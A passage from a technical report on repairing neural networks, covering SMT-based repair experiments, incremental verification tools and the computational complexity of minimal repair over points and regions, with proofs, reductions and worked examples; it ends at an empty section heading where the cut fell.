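To preserve those decisions, they add "soft" constraints, of which the solver must satisfy at least a given number. In the simplest version, each soft constraint requires the correct label on one training point. They raise the required number until the solver no longer finds a repair. On the 22-parameter network, when repairs of two regions had to label only one training point correctly, their accuracies ranged from 20% to 97%. When repairs had to label at least 1,500 of the 1,562 points correctly, the solver found just two, with accuracies of 96.3% and 97.1%.

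Cohen and Stricman also tried constraints that keep the label fixed throughout each cell of a grid, or throughout the area closest to each sample point, but these were far slower. For single-parameter repairs of one region, the solver took 32 seconds in total with training points, 6,397 seconds with grid cells and 13,994 seconds with the areas around sample points. This is probably because a training point fixes the input, while a cell adds a condition that must hold for infinitely many inputs.

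### Results on two small networks

Both test networks have two inputs and two possible labels. The smaller has one hidden layer of four neurons, and the larger has two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Their original accuracies are 99.5% and 100%, respectively. Each repaired network had to give one label throughout a neighbourhood of a chosen point, or throughout two such neighbourhoods at once.

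The comparison method repeatedly verifies the network, adds points from the faulty region to the training data and retrains. The table gives the accuracy of the best repair the solver found and of the retrained network.

| Network | Region repaired | Parameters freed | SMT solver | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 parameters | First | 1 | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| | First | 2 | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| | Second | 1 | 99.3% | 96.4% |
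| | Both | 2 | 97.4% | 94.6% |
| 162 parameters | First | 1 | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| | Second | 1 | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| | Both | 2 | 99.6% | 96.1% |

The solver's best repairs are more accurate than the retrained networks in every row except the first. But each was picked from many trials using the same accuracy measure, while retraining was run once per case. Cohen and Stricman acknowledge that the retraining method could be tuned further.

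The solver also took much longer than retraining, which took at most a few tens of seconds. For the first region of the smaller network, freeing one parameter at a time took less than seven minutes of solver time, and freeing every pair took about 26 hours. Cohen and Stricman say that their method can produce correct networks with up to a few hundred parameters, and expect it to become intractable beyond that. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, by their count.

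### Making each verification cheaper

The counterexample loop verifies a series of slightly different networks, and a verifier normally starts from scratch on each one. Incremental verification instead reuses work from an earlier network, which in principle helps with the kind of step that Goldberger and colleagues could not finish.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool for verifiers that use branch and bound. When the bounds on the outputs are too loose to prove the specification, such a verifier can split the problem into a neuron's active and inactive cases, and these splits form a tree. IVAN saves the tree, removes splits that did little to improve the bounds, and uses the rest as the starting point for verifying the changed network.

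Ugare and colleagues report that verification was on average 2.4 times faster in their tests on image classifiers and 3.8 times faster on ACAS Xu networks. They changed the networks by rounding the weights to 16 or 8 bits, not by repairing them. On one digit classifier, verification was 4.4 times faster after 16-bit rounding but only 2.0 times faster after the coarser 8-bit rounding. If repairs behave similarly, verification should speed up more after smaller repairs.

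They also calculate how much the last layer can change before the old tree might no longer be enough. In the small network, the repair t = 35/17 gives label 1 a lead of at least 0.1 throughout the square, where h₂ is at most 2.3. By their formula, the old tree still proves that label 1 doesn't lose anywhere in the square after any further last-layer change of size up to 0.1/(2.3√2), or about 0.031. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes.

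Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, built a similar tool, DeepInc, on top of Marabou. It checks whether the old proof still works in each branch of the search. Where the old search found a counterexample, DeepInc looks for a new one in that branch and nearby ones. They report speed-ups of several orders of magnitude in some cases where a property holds both before and after the change.

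The loop never has such a case for the property under repair, because every verification except the last finds a counterexample. The largest gains would instead come from checking other properties that already hold and should still hold after the repair. Yang and colleagues also propose a repair method that limits how much the weights can change, so that these other properties are likely to still hold, and uses DeepInc to check whether the violated property now holds.

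## How hard is optimal repair when only finitely many inputs must be corrected?

The methods for a finite list of inputs range from a single linear program to searches that give no lower bound. Complexity theory explains much of this difference. It classifies decision problems by how fast the time needed to solve them grows with the length of their description. Here the problem is to decide whether a repair exists within distance δ, and the description contains the network, the faulty inputs and their requirements, the weights that may change and the budget δ, with all numbers rational.

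### P, NP and ∃ℝ

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Linear programming is in P.

NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause of a formula true, where each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The choice is the certificate. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP has a polynomial-time translation to it, called a reduction. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP, as 3-SAT is. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe that P and NP differ.

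∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, is the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. A solution may be irrational or need an enormous number of digits, so it can't always serve as a short certificate. ∃ℝ contains NP, and most researchers expect, but have not proved, that it is strictly larger. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, illustrate the difficulty with the problem of packing eleven unit squares into the smallest possible square. A modest-sized polynomial system can express whether the eleven squares fit into a given square, but mathematicians know only that the minimum side length lies between about 3.788 and 3.878.

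### Changing only the output layer

When each faulty input has a fixed target label, a minimal repair of the output layer under the L1 or L∞ norm can be found by solving a linear program of polynomial size, so this case is in P.

Fixed labels are essential here. If some inputs may take any label except their present one, repairing the output layer is NP-hard. The argument goes back to Blum and Rivest's 1992 proof that training a network of three neurons is NP-complete. It starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a set of items can be split into two groups so that no triple from a given list lies entirely in one group. Each item and each triple is represented by a vector of hidden values, with a 1 for every item it contains and 0 elsewhere. The repair must give label 3 to every triple and to the zero vector, and some other label to each individual item.

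Given a repair, we put an item in group 1 if label 1 beats label 3 on it, and in group 2 otherwise. Label 1's lead over label 3 is a linear function plus a bias, so its value on a triple is the sum of its values on the three items, minus twice its value on the zero vector. If all three items were in group 1, the lead would be positive on the triple, where label 3 has to win. The same argument applies to group 2 and label 2. Conversely, any valid split gives a repair.

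Minimizing the number of changed weights also makes repairing the output layer hard, even with fixed labels. Natarajan (1995), in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*, studied how to find the vector x with the fewest non-zero entries for which Ax is within ε of b. *Variable Selection is Hard* (2014) describes his proof that this is NP-hard by reduction from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, which asks whether some of a given list of three-element subsets cover every number from 1 to m exactly once.

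In the usual construction, A has a row for each of the m numbers and a column for each subset, with a 1 wherever the subset contains the number, and b consists of ones. Each column has three ones, so k non-zero entries in x can affect at most 3k rows. Every entry of Ax must be non-zero, so k is at least m/3. *A Relaxation Argument for Optimization in Neural Networks and Non-Convex Compressed Sensing* (2020) states that an exact cover therefore exists if and only if the sparsest solution of Ax = b has m/3 non-zero entries.

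To adapt the construction to repair, let each row of A hold the hidden values on one faulty input. Suppose all output weights start at zero and label 1's score must exceed label 2's by 0.1 on every input. Changing a weight from hidden neuron j helps only on the three inputs in subset j. Repairing all m inputs therefore takes at least m/3 changed weights, and m/3 are enough if and only if an exact cover exists.

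With six inputs and the subsets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, it is enough to change two weights, raising those from the first and third neurons into y₁ to 0.1. If {2, 5, 6} replaces {4, 5, 6}, no two subsets cover all six inputs, and the minimum rises to three changes.

Approximating the minimum repair is also hard. If the subsets can have any size, the minimum number of changed weights is the smallest number of subsets that cover every input, which is the set cover problem. *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (2014) uses set cover to show that approximating the sparsest solution to within a factor of (1 − α) ln n is NP-hard for any α between 0 and 1. The same hardness result applies to repair, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an L0 repair with, for example, at most twice the minimum number of changes.

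Some mixed-integer objectives combine an error term with a penalty for each changed weight instead of imposing a strict requirement. In *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019) revise the existing hardness proofs for the corresponding problem in linear systems and give a new one based on Natarajan's construction.

The L0 decision problem is in NP, because a list of the changed weights reduces it to a linear program. For any fixed number of changes, the problem is in P, since an algorithm can try every combination of that many weights. For the 1,500 output weights of Goldberger and colleagues' digit classifier, searching for a two-weight repair would require solving up to 1,124,250 linear programs.

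### Changing one hidden layer

The decision problem is in NP when a hidden layer changes, because the activation patterns after the repair can serve as a certificate. They are short, and once they are fixed, a linear program determines whether a change within the budget produces them and meets the requirements.

Sälzer and Lange (2022) use this argument for verification in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. Katz and colleagues, who built the verifier Reluplex, had claimed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They used the counterexample itself as the certificate, but did not show that some counterexample always has a short enough description. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern as the certificate, and a standard result on linear programs then guarantees a counterexample with a short description.

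The 2017 hardness proof also had an error. It relied on a small subnetwork meant to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1, but that subnetwork accepts every input between them. Katz and colleagues later corrected this, and Sälzer and Lange give another correction. Sälzer and Lange also prove that verification remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer, and for deeper networks whose weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value.

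These results don't immediately show that repair is hard. Goldberger and colleagues reduce one-layer repair to verification, which shows only that one-layer repair is no harder than verification. A hardness proof must instead reduce a hard problem to repair.

The following proof is derived here from Lemma 2.5 in Wurm's 2026 paper, which does not itself apply the lemma to repair. For a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses, the lemma constructs a ReLU network M with one input z for each variable. For a variable p, the network computes two values between 0 and 1:

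value of p = 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1)

value of not-p = 2·ReLU(½ − z) − 2·ReLU(−z)

At z = 1, p has value 1 and not-p has value 0. At z = 0 the values are swapped, and at z = ½ both are 0. The value of each clause is the sum of the values of its three terms, capped at 1. M outputs the sum of the clause values.

On inputs of 0 and 1, M therefore counts the satisfied clauses. For other inputs, we can round each z to 1 if it is above ½ and to 0 otherwise. A term with a positive value is true after rounding, so a clause that is false after rounding contributes nothing, and every other clause contributes at most 1. So the output of M is at most the number of clauses that the rounded input satisfies.

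Placing M behind a new first layer with a single input u turns this into a repair problem. Each z is now ReLU(w·u), where w is an adjustable weight that starts at ½. No other weight may change. Label 1's score is the output of M, and label 2's score is the constant m − ½. On the faulty input u = 1, every z starts at ½, so label 1 scores 0 and label 2 wins. The specification requires label 1 to win by 0.1.

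- If some assignment satisfies the formula, set w to 1 for each true variable and to 0 for each false one. Every weight changes by exactly ½, label 1 scores m, and it wins by ½.
- If a repair exists, label 1 scores at least m − 0.4. The rounded input then satisfies more than m − 1 clauses, which means all m of them.

A repair within L∞ distance ½ therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the decision problem for one hidden layer is NP-complete.

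Consider the two-clause formula (p or q or r) and (not-p or not-q or not-r), for which label 2 scores 1.5:

| Weights for p, q, r | Largest change | First clause | Second clause | Label 1's score | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | Yes |

The last row is a minimal L∞ repair. The minimum can be below ½, but the proof only depends on whether a repair exists within a budget of ½.

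For the unsatisfiable formula (p or p or p) and (not-p or not-p or not-p), the values of p and not-p are never both positive, so label 1 scores at most 1 for any weight, and no change to this layer repairs the network. The second half of the proof doesn't use the budget, so deciding whether the layer has any repair is NP-hard. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a repair within any given factor of the minimum, in any norm.

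Repair is easy in some restricted cases, such as the small network with inputs (x₁, x₂), where no ReLUs follow the hidden layer. For one faulty input and an L∞ budget, each hidden value can vary independently within an interval. The outputs are linear in the hidden values, so linear programming solves the problem. This works for any network with one hidden layer, however wide. The formula network is harder because two more ReLU layers follow the weights that change.

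### Changing every layer

If every weight may change by any amount, deciding whether a repair exists includes exact training as a special case. Exact training is the problem of deciding whether a given architecture has weights that produce a listed target output for every listed input. It becomes a repair problem when we start from any weights and use the targets as the specification.

Abrahamsen and colleagues proved that exact training is ∃ℝ-complete, even with one hidden layer, three outputs, data made of zeros and ones, and neurons that apply no activation function. Their proof uses data points to impose equations on the weights. If an input of 1 passes through a weight y and then a weight z, and the output must be 1, then yz = 1. Other data points impose equations of the form x + y = z. Solving systems of equations of these two forms is as hard as any problem in ∃ℝ.

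That proof uses a specially chosen architecture with many connections missing. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proves the same result for fully connected ReLU networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer. With a single output, the problem is only NP-complete. The paper also shows that some training problems with whole-number data have only irrational solutions.

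Repair usually leaves some weights fixed. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue by Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, credits Zhang with proving in 1992 that training is ∃ℝ-complete when some weights are given in advance.

Training results are less informative about repairs that correct a few inputs in a large network. Bertschinger and colleagues note that a network with more hidden neurons than data points can always fit them exactly, unless the same input appears with different outputs. In such a network, a repair always exists if every layer may change, and the difficulty is finding one within a budget.

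### Narrow weight ranges and shared weights

Wurm's Theorem 6.4 includes a budget. Wurm asks whether faults in a network's stored weights could produce a forbidden output. Each weight can vary within its own interval around its original value, and some weights can't vary at all. The hardness proof fixes the network's only input at 1, so it also applies to pointwise repair of one input, with an L∞ budget that differs from weight to weight. It encodes a system of equations in unknowns ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on:

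1. For each unknown, a weight leads from the input to a neuron. The input is 1, so the neuron's value equals the weight.
2. An equation ξ₁ + ξ₂ = ξ₃ becomes a requirement on the values of the three neurons.
3. For an equation ξ₁ξ₂ = 1, the network uses one stored weight q on two connections. One leads from the first neuron to an output m, so m = qξ₁. The other leads from the input to an output o, so o = q. Requiring o = ξ₂ and m = 1 gives ξ₁ξ₂ = 1.

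For example, suppose the equations are ξ₁ + ξ₁ = ξ₂ and ξ₁ξ₂ = 1. The stored weights are 0.7 for ξ₁ and 1.4 for both ξ₂ and q, and each can move by up to 0.02. Before the repair, m is 0.98. The equations give 2ξ₁² = 1, so the only repair sets the weights to 1/√2 ≈ 0.7071 and √2 ≈ 1.4142. These values are within the budget, but no finite decimal can represent them exactly.

Wurm proves that the problem is ∃ℝ-complete for networks whose neurons apply no activation function. If the weights are fixed, every standard verification question about such a network is in P, so the added difficulty comes entirely from multiplying unknown weights by unknown neuron values. The result also holds for ReLU networks, because every neuron in the construction has a positive value. The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete when the intervals shrink as any fixed power of the number of weights, so requiring a very small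 repair does not make it easier in the worst case.

The proof depends on using q twice. Convolutional networks share weights in this way, but in an ordinary fully connected network each weight belongs to one connection. Wurm leaves the complexity of the unshared case open.

Sharing is unnecessary for a list of several inputs, by an argument this report derives from the same system of equations. Let the weights p₁ and p₂ lead from separate inputs into hidden neurons v₁ and v₂, and let an adjustable weight q lead from v₁ to an output m. Let a spare input also feed v₁ with a fixed weight of 1, and let the weight from v₂ to m be fixed at −1.

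- One listed input activates only p₁, which gives m = qp₁. The specification requires this to be 1.
- Another activates the spare input and p₂, which gives m = q − p₂. The specification requires this to be 0.

Together these give p₁p₂ = 1, and further outputs with fixed weights can impose the sums. Pointwise repair with narrow intervals is therefore ∃ℝ-complete for ordinary ReLU networks too, if the list can contain several inputs and some weights are fixed. The unshared case with only one input remains open.

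These results also limit the use of mixed-integer programming. Deciding whether a mixed-integer linear program has a solution is in NP, so a polynomial-time procedure that turned every such repair problem into an equivalent program would make ∃ℝ equal to NP. Wurm points out that a mixed-integer encoding of polynomial size is therefore impossible unless the two classes are equal. The products of unknowns already ruled out an exact linear description of the set of repairs. Unless ∃ℝ equals NP, the complexity result also rules out compact encodings that only preserve the yes-or-no answer. Restricting the weight changes to a fixed grid avoids this limit, because the chosen grid values are then a short certificate and the problem is in NP.

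### Why decoupled networks avoid the hardness

Sotoudeh and Thakur describe single-layer repair as NP-hard, but they can find a minimal repair of any single layer in polynomial time by repairing a different kind of network, which they call a decoupled network.

A decoupled network has two copies of the weights. The activation copy runs as an ordinary ReLU network and only determines which hidden neurons are on. The value copy computes the output. Each of its hidden neurons outputs its weighted sum if the matching neuron in the activation copy is on, and zero otherwise. When the two copies are identical, the decoupled network computes the same function as the original.

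The repair changes one layer of the value copy and leaves the activation copy alone. The activation pattern on each input is then fixed, so the outputs are linear in the weight changes and a linear program can find the smallest change in L1 or L∞ norm. The method also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh by replacing them with their tangents at the points the activation copy determines.

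In the small network on (3, 4), changing the first layer of the value copy leaves h₁ at zero and makes h₂ equal to 3b₁ + 4b₂ + 2, with no ReLU applied. For label 1 to win by 0.1, h₂ must be at most −0.05. The smallest L∞ distance is therefore 2.05/7, or about 0.293, compared with 0.721 for the ordinary network. The distance is smaller because h₂ can be negative. In an ordinary ReLU network with the same weights, h₂ would be zero and the labels would tie.

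The decoupled version can also lack a repair that the ordinary network has. In the formula network, the weights of ½ leave every ReLU inside M at zero, so they are all off in the activation copy. Label 1's score then stays at zero regardless of the value copy's first layer. The linear program therefore correctly finds no decoupled repair of that layer, even when the formula is satisfiable and the ordinary network has a repair.

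Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore guarantee minimality only for single-layer repairs of decoupled networks. The repaired network also needs two sets of weights, and its output can jump where the activation pattern changes.

### Hard instances and typical ones

All these hardness results concern the worst case. They imply that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance, assuming the relevant complexity classes differ. They don't show that a typical trained network is hard to repair, because the proofs use networks built to encode formulas or equations. Solvers often handle large instances of NP-complete problems, and Bertschinger and colleagues point out that specialised heuristics work well even for placing guards in an art gallery, which is ∃ℝ-complete.

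The ∃ℝ results also depend on exact output values. Abrahamsen and colleagues don't know whether training to within a small error of the optimum is equally hard, and they regard their theorem as only an indication of practical difficulty. Bertschinger and colleagues suggest that allowing small errors might put the problem in NP, but they know of no proof. These questions matter more for repair than the need for irrational weights, because a repair usually only has to satisfy a margin and be close to the minimum size.

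A 2026 result by Soltanalian, which Wurm discusses, suggests that hard instances of verification can stay hard when their weights change slightly. Soltanalian adds random noise to every weight and bias and shows that no complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on the resulting networks, unless NP problems have efficient randomised algorithms. Because the noise is added to worst-case networks, the result does not describe networks produced by training. Neither paper proves a similar result for minimal repair.

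The table lists the cases from this section. "Derived here" marks results that rest on the short arguments above.

| Weights that may change | Inputs and requirement | Distance | Complexity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | Several inputs, fixed labels | L1 or L∞ | P | Linear programming |
| Output layer | Several inputs, some with a free choice of new label | Any size | NP-complete | Derived here, after Blum and Rivest |
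| Output layer | Several inputs, fixed labels | L0 | NP-complete | Adapted here from Natarajan |
| First layer, with one hidden layer in the network | One input | L∞ | P | Derived here |
| One hidden layer, with more ReLU layers after it | One input | L0, L1 or L∞ | NP-complete | Derived here from Wurm's lemma |
| One layer of a decoupled network | Several inputs, fixed labels | L1 or L∞ | P | Sotoudeh and Thakur |
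| All layers | Several inputs, exact outputs | Any size | ∃ℝ-complete | Abrahamsen and colleagues; Bertschinger and colleagues |
| Several layers, shared weights | One input, exact outputs | A separate interval for each weight | ∃ℝ-complete | Wurm |
| Several layers, no shared weights | One input, exact outputs | A separate interval for each weight | Open | Wurm |
| Several layers, no shared weights | Several inputs, exact outputs | A separate interval for each weight | ∃ℝ-complete | Derived here |

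## How hard is optimal repair when a whole region must be corrected?

Checking a proposed repair on a region is already a verification problem, and a repair algorithm has to solve it while still choosing the weights. It must decide whether some weights within the budget make the network correct on every input in the region. The classes co-NP, Σ₂ᵖ and ∃∀ℝ describe how hard this is.

### Some weights, all inputs

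Verification, where the weights are fixed, is in co-NP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate. Here the certificate is again an activation pattern, taken from a counterexample, together with the output inequality that the counterexample violates. Sälzer and Lange (2021) proved in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so verification is co-NP-complete.

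Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems of the form "is there a y such that for all z a quickly checkable condition holds", where y and z are strings of polynomial length. Equivalently, it is the class of problems an NP algorithm could solve if it could also call a solver for NP-complete problems, such as a complete verifier, and get each answer in a single step. It contains both NP and co-NP.

In ∃∀ℝ, y and z are lists of real numbers, and the condition consists of polynomial equations and inequalities. *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (Schaefer and Štefankovič, 2022) shows that the class stays the same if the condition may use only strict inequalities, or if every variable must lie between −1 and 1. ∃∀ℝ contains Σ₂ᵖ and ∃ℝ, and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The paper also cites a 1985 theorem by Sontag that real-valued problems of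 this form give exactly Σ₂ᵖ without multiplication, so any difference between Σ₂ᵖ and ∃∀ℝ comes from products of unknowns.

Meiburg (2026) claims in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* that ∃ℝ, ∃∀ℝ and every higher level with a fixed number of quantifier blocks lie in the counting hierarchy, a family of classes inside PSPACE based on counting solutions. If correct, this would improve on the PSPACE limit. ChatGPT wrote nearly all of the proof, and researchers are still checking it. OpenAI released a similar proof on 6 October 2026.

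### Repair is at least as hard as verification

With a budget of zero, no weight can change, so the repair question is whether the network already meets the specification. Answering that is co-NP-hard, so region repair is also co-NP-hard, for every norm and every choice of changeable layers.

The formula network M gives an example. Its output is at most the number of clauses that the rounded input satisfies. As before, label 1 has score M and label 2 has score m − ½, where m is the number of clauses. Label 2 has the higher score on every input between 0 and 1 exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

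The problem is still hard with a positive budget. If the only changeable weights lead from an input that is always zero, changing them has no effect, so deciding whether a repair exists still means verifying the original network.

A single point is a region, so the hardness results for one faulty input still apply. Region repair is both NP-hard and co-NP-hard if the repair may change a hidden layer followed by more ReLU layers. Unless NP equals co-NP, the problem is in neither class, so neither its "yes" answers nor its "no" answers always have short certificates.

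### Wurm's repair problem

Wurm formally defines this problem as REPAIR. An instance contains a network with its original weights, a polytope A of inputs, a system B of linear inequalities on the outputs, a set W of permitted weights and a whole number k. The problem is to decide whether W contains weights that differ from the originals in at most k places and make the network's output satisfy B for every input in A.

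The budget k limits the L0 distance. W can also impose an L∞ limit by confining each weight to an interval around its original value. If several connections share one stored weight, changing it counts once.

Wurm's Proposition 8.2 puts REPAIR in Σ₂ᵖ if the changed weights must lie on a finite grid, and in ∃∀ℝ if they can vary continuously. The paper is a single-author preprint dated 25 September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to examine it. Wurm says that the language model Claude helped draft arguments and that he checked every proof. The proof of Proposition 8.2 is short enough to check here.

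When weights are restricted to a grid, a repair can be described by a short list y of the weights that change and their new values. If ten of 13,000 weights change to 16-bit values, each change needs 14 bits to identify the weight and 16 for its value, so y takes 300 bits. Once y is fixed, checking the repair is ordinary verification. Let z be a possible certificate of failure, consisting of an activation pattern and an output inequality. A linear program checks in polynomial time whether any input in A has that pattern and violates that inequality. A repair exists if there is a y such that, for every z, no such input exists, which is the form that defines Σ₂ᵖ.

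**Continuous weights.** A repair may now need irrational weights, so y may have no finite description. The proof instead writes the whole problem as a sentence about real numbers. For the small network, with t again the change to the weight from h₂ to y₁, the sentence is the earlier SMT formula with the hidden values and outputs written out:

∃t ∀x₁, x₂, h₁, h₂, y₁, y₂: if

(x₁, x₂) is in the region,

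h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂),

y₁ = h₁ + (t − 1)h₂, y₂ = −h₁ + h₂,

then y₁ ≥ y₂ + 0.1

The hidden values can go under "for all" with the inputs because the weights and inputs determine them. Each ReLU becomes a polynomial condition, because h = max(0, z) holds exactly when h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. The product (t − 1)h₂ takes the sentence outside the multiplication-free case, so Sontag's theorem does not apply, but the sentence still has the form that defines ∃∀ℝ.

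Wurm does not explain in the proof how to express the limit of k changes. It is enough to add a variable vᵢ for each weight θᵢ, with the conditions vᵢ(1 − vᵢ) = 0 and (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)(1 − vᵢ) = 0, where θᵢ⁰ is the original weight. These conditions force vᵢ to be 1 whenever the weight changes, so requiring the sum of the vᵢ to be at most k limits the number of changes to k.

### Are these limits exact?

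Both parts of the proposition are upper bounds, so REPAIR is no harder than the hardest problems in each class but could be easier. Wurm conjectures that REPAIR is complete for Σ₂ᵖ on a grid and for ∃∀ℝ with continuous weights, and lists this among the open problems.

The closest published result is from Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. They prove that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has parameters that keep its label constant in a neighbourhood of one input. Their inputs have fixed precision, and the problem does not limit how much the parameters can change. It does restrict which parameters are valid, because otherwise setting all the output weights to zero would give a constant label. As printed, their formula says that valid parameters imply robustness, so any invalid choice would satisfy it. They presumably meant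 to require that the parameters be both valid and robust.

The grid half of Wurm's conjecture also appears to follow from another theorem in the same paper, by an argument derived in this report. The theorem, which concerns backdoors, states that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether some pattern of values, written over a few chosen inputs, forces a given label whatever the other inputs are. Its proof starts from the problem of deciding, for a formula with two groups of variables, p and q, whether some assignment to p makes the formula false for every assignment to q.

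In the repair version of this problem, the q variables are inputs between 0 and 1. Each p variable is an adjustable weight, which can be only 0 or 1, on a connection from an input fixed at 1. The q inputs and p values feed the formula network, and label 2, whose score is always m − ½, must have the highest score on the whole region.

- If some choice of the p variables leaves the formula unsatisfiable, the matching weights keep M at m − 1 or below on every input, so label 2 wins.
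- If no choice does, then for every setting of the weights some input gives M = m, and label 1 wins there.

A repair therefore exists exactly when such a choice exists. For the formula (p or q) and (p or not-q), label 2 scores 1.5. With the weight for p at 1, label 1 scores 2 whenever q is 0 or 1, so the network violates the specification. Changing only that weight to 0 repairs the network, because the values of q and not-q are then never both positive and label 1 scores at most 1 on the whole region.

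With continuous weights there is a loophole, which Wurm found in the backdoor problem. A weight of ½ makes p and not-p both zero, so p has no truth value. A further output can close the loophole in repair. For each adjustable weight w, add the output

e = ReLU(½ − ReLU(w − ½) − ReLU(½ − w))

and require e ≤ 0. For weights between 0 and 1, e is zero only at 0 and 1, so the repair must again choose a truth value. Continuous REPAIR is therefore Σ₂ᵖ-hard too.

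This construction changes only weights from an input fixed at 1, which act as biases. Biases are added to the weighted sums and never multiply another unknown, so region repair that changes only biases is in Σ₂ᵖ by Sontag's theorem. This problem is therefore Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even though the biases are continuous.

When weights anywhere in the network may change, REPAIR is also ∃ℝ-hard, because Wurm's Theorem 6.4 already applies to an input fixed at 1. Continuous REPAIR therefore lies between these lower bounds and the upper bound ∃∀ℝ, and its completeness is still a conjecture.

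In 2022, Cohen and Stricman stated the region problem as a formula and called it Σ₂-complete, without giving a proof in that passage. The claim fits the case where weights are restricted to a grid, but their formula uses real-valued weights and is general enough to include exact training, which is ∃ℝ-complete. If the real-valued problem were in Σ₂ᵖ, all of ∃ℝ would be too, which nobody has proved.

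### The output layer is a middle case

If only the output layer changes, region repair is much closer in difficulty to verification. We derive this here for a bounded polytope of inputs, a fixed list of linear inequalities on the outputs, and the L1 or L∞ distance.

As in pointwise repair, each input x gives linear inequalities on the weight changes, and each inequality defines a half-space of changes. The acceptable changes are the intersection of these half-spaces, so they form a convex set.

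Finitely many half-spaces define this set. The region splits into polytopes, each with a single activation pattern, and the worst violation in each polytope is at a corner, as in a linear model. There can be exponentially many corners, but each has rational coordinates with a polynomial number of digits.

Helly's theorem states that if finitely many convex sets in n-dimensional space have no point in common, then some n + 1 or fewer of them also have no point in common. Here n is the number of changeable weights, and the sets are the half-spaces and the set of changes within the budget. If no repair fits the budget, a list of at most n + 1 inputs is therefore enough to prove it. Checking the proof only requires running the network on those inputs and solving one linear program. "No" answers thus have short certificates, and the decision problem is co-NP-complete, like verification.

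When only t can change in the small network, the single input (2.9, 4.1) is such a proof for the square around (3, 4), because it rules out every t below about 2.059. A proof for an output layer with 1,500 weights would need at most 1,501 inputs, though finding the right ones may be hard.

The ellipsoid method, an algorithm for convex problems, can find the smallest repair with a verifier's help. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains the smallest repair and gives the verifier the weight change at the centre. If the verifier returns a counterexample, its half-space rules out the centre and at least half of the ellipsoid. If the centre is a valid repair, the algorithm rules out changes at least as large as that one. In either case, it encloses the remaining changes in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats.

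Every half-space has a short description, so a standard result guarantees that the exact minimum is found after polynomially many steps. Each step takes polynomially many calls to an NP solver. These calls can determine the counterexample's activation pattern one neuron at a time, and a linear program then finds a corner. The same argument works for one layer of a decoupled network, where the outputs are also linear in the weight changes.

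The argument fails if the specification accepts several labels, as in the 2020 aircraft experiment, because the set of acceptable changes may then not be convex. It also fails for the L0 distance, because averaging two changes that each alter a different single weight gives a change that alters both.

### What a verifier can do in a limited number of calls

An algorithm that does polynomial work and makes polynomially many calls to an NP solver can solve only problems in the class Δ₂ᵖ, which lies inside Σ₂ᵖ. If such an algorithm could solve a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, the polynomial hierarchy (a sequence of classes with more and more alternating quantifiers) would collapse to Δ₂ᵖ, which most researchers consider unlikely.

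Wurm uses this reasoning to conclude that polynomially many robustness checks cannot solve every case of backdoor detection. The same would follow for any form of repair proved Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which includes repair on a grid and repair that changes only biases if the arguments above are correct. The counterexample loop would then sometimes need more than polynomially many rounds, since each round needs only polynomially many NP-solver calls.

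A tool could still solve every instance with an exponentially long search, and many practical instances quickly. A verifier can also check any repair that a heuristic proposes. But no tool could guarantee that a polynomial number of verifier calls always finds a repair or proves that none exists. Marro and Lombardi observe that Boolean problems with "there is" followed by "for all" are much harder in practice than plain satisfiability problems, and conjecture that the same is true of robust training.

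### Why rounding changes the problem

Rounding can break a valid repair, as the first-layer example showed, and the minimum on a grid can be larger than the continuous minimum. On the square around (3, 4), rounding the continuous minimum to the nearest multiple of 0.05 gives t = 2.05, which fails. The smallest valid multiple is 2.10. Each weight can round up or down, so with many weights there may be exponentially many combinations to try.

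A continuous repair can also exist when the grid contains none. One example is a formula network with the single clause (p or not-p), where an adjustable weight w between 0 and 1 sets the value of p. Label 1 scores |2w − 1| and label 2 scores ½. If label 2 must win, any w strictly between ¼ and ¾ is a repair, but 0 and 1 both fail. A grid containing only 0 and 1 therefore has no repair, and a continuous search cannot establish this.

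### Finite-precision arithmetic

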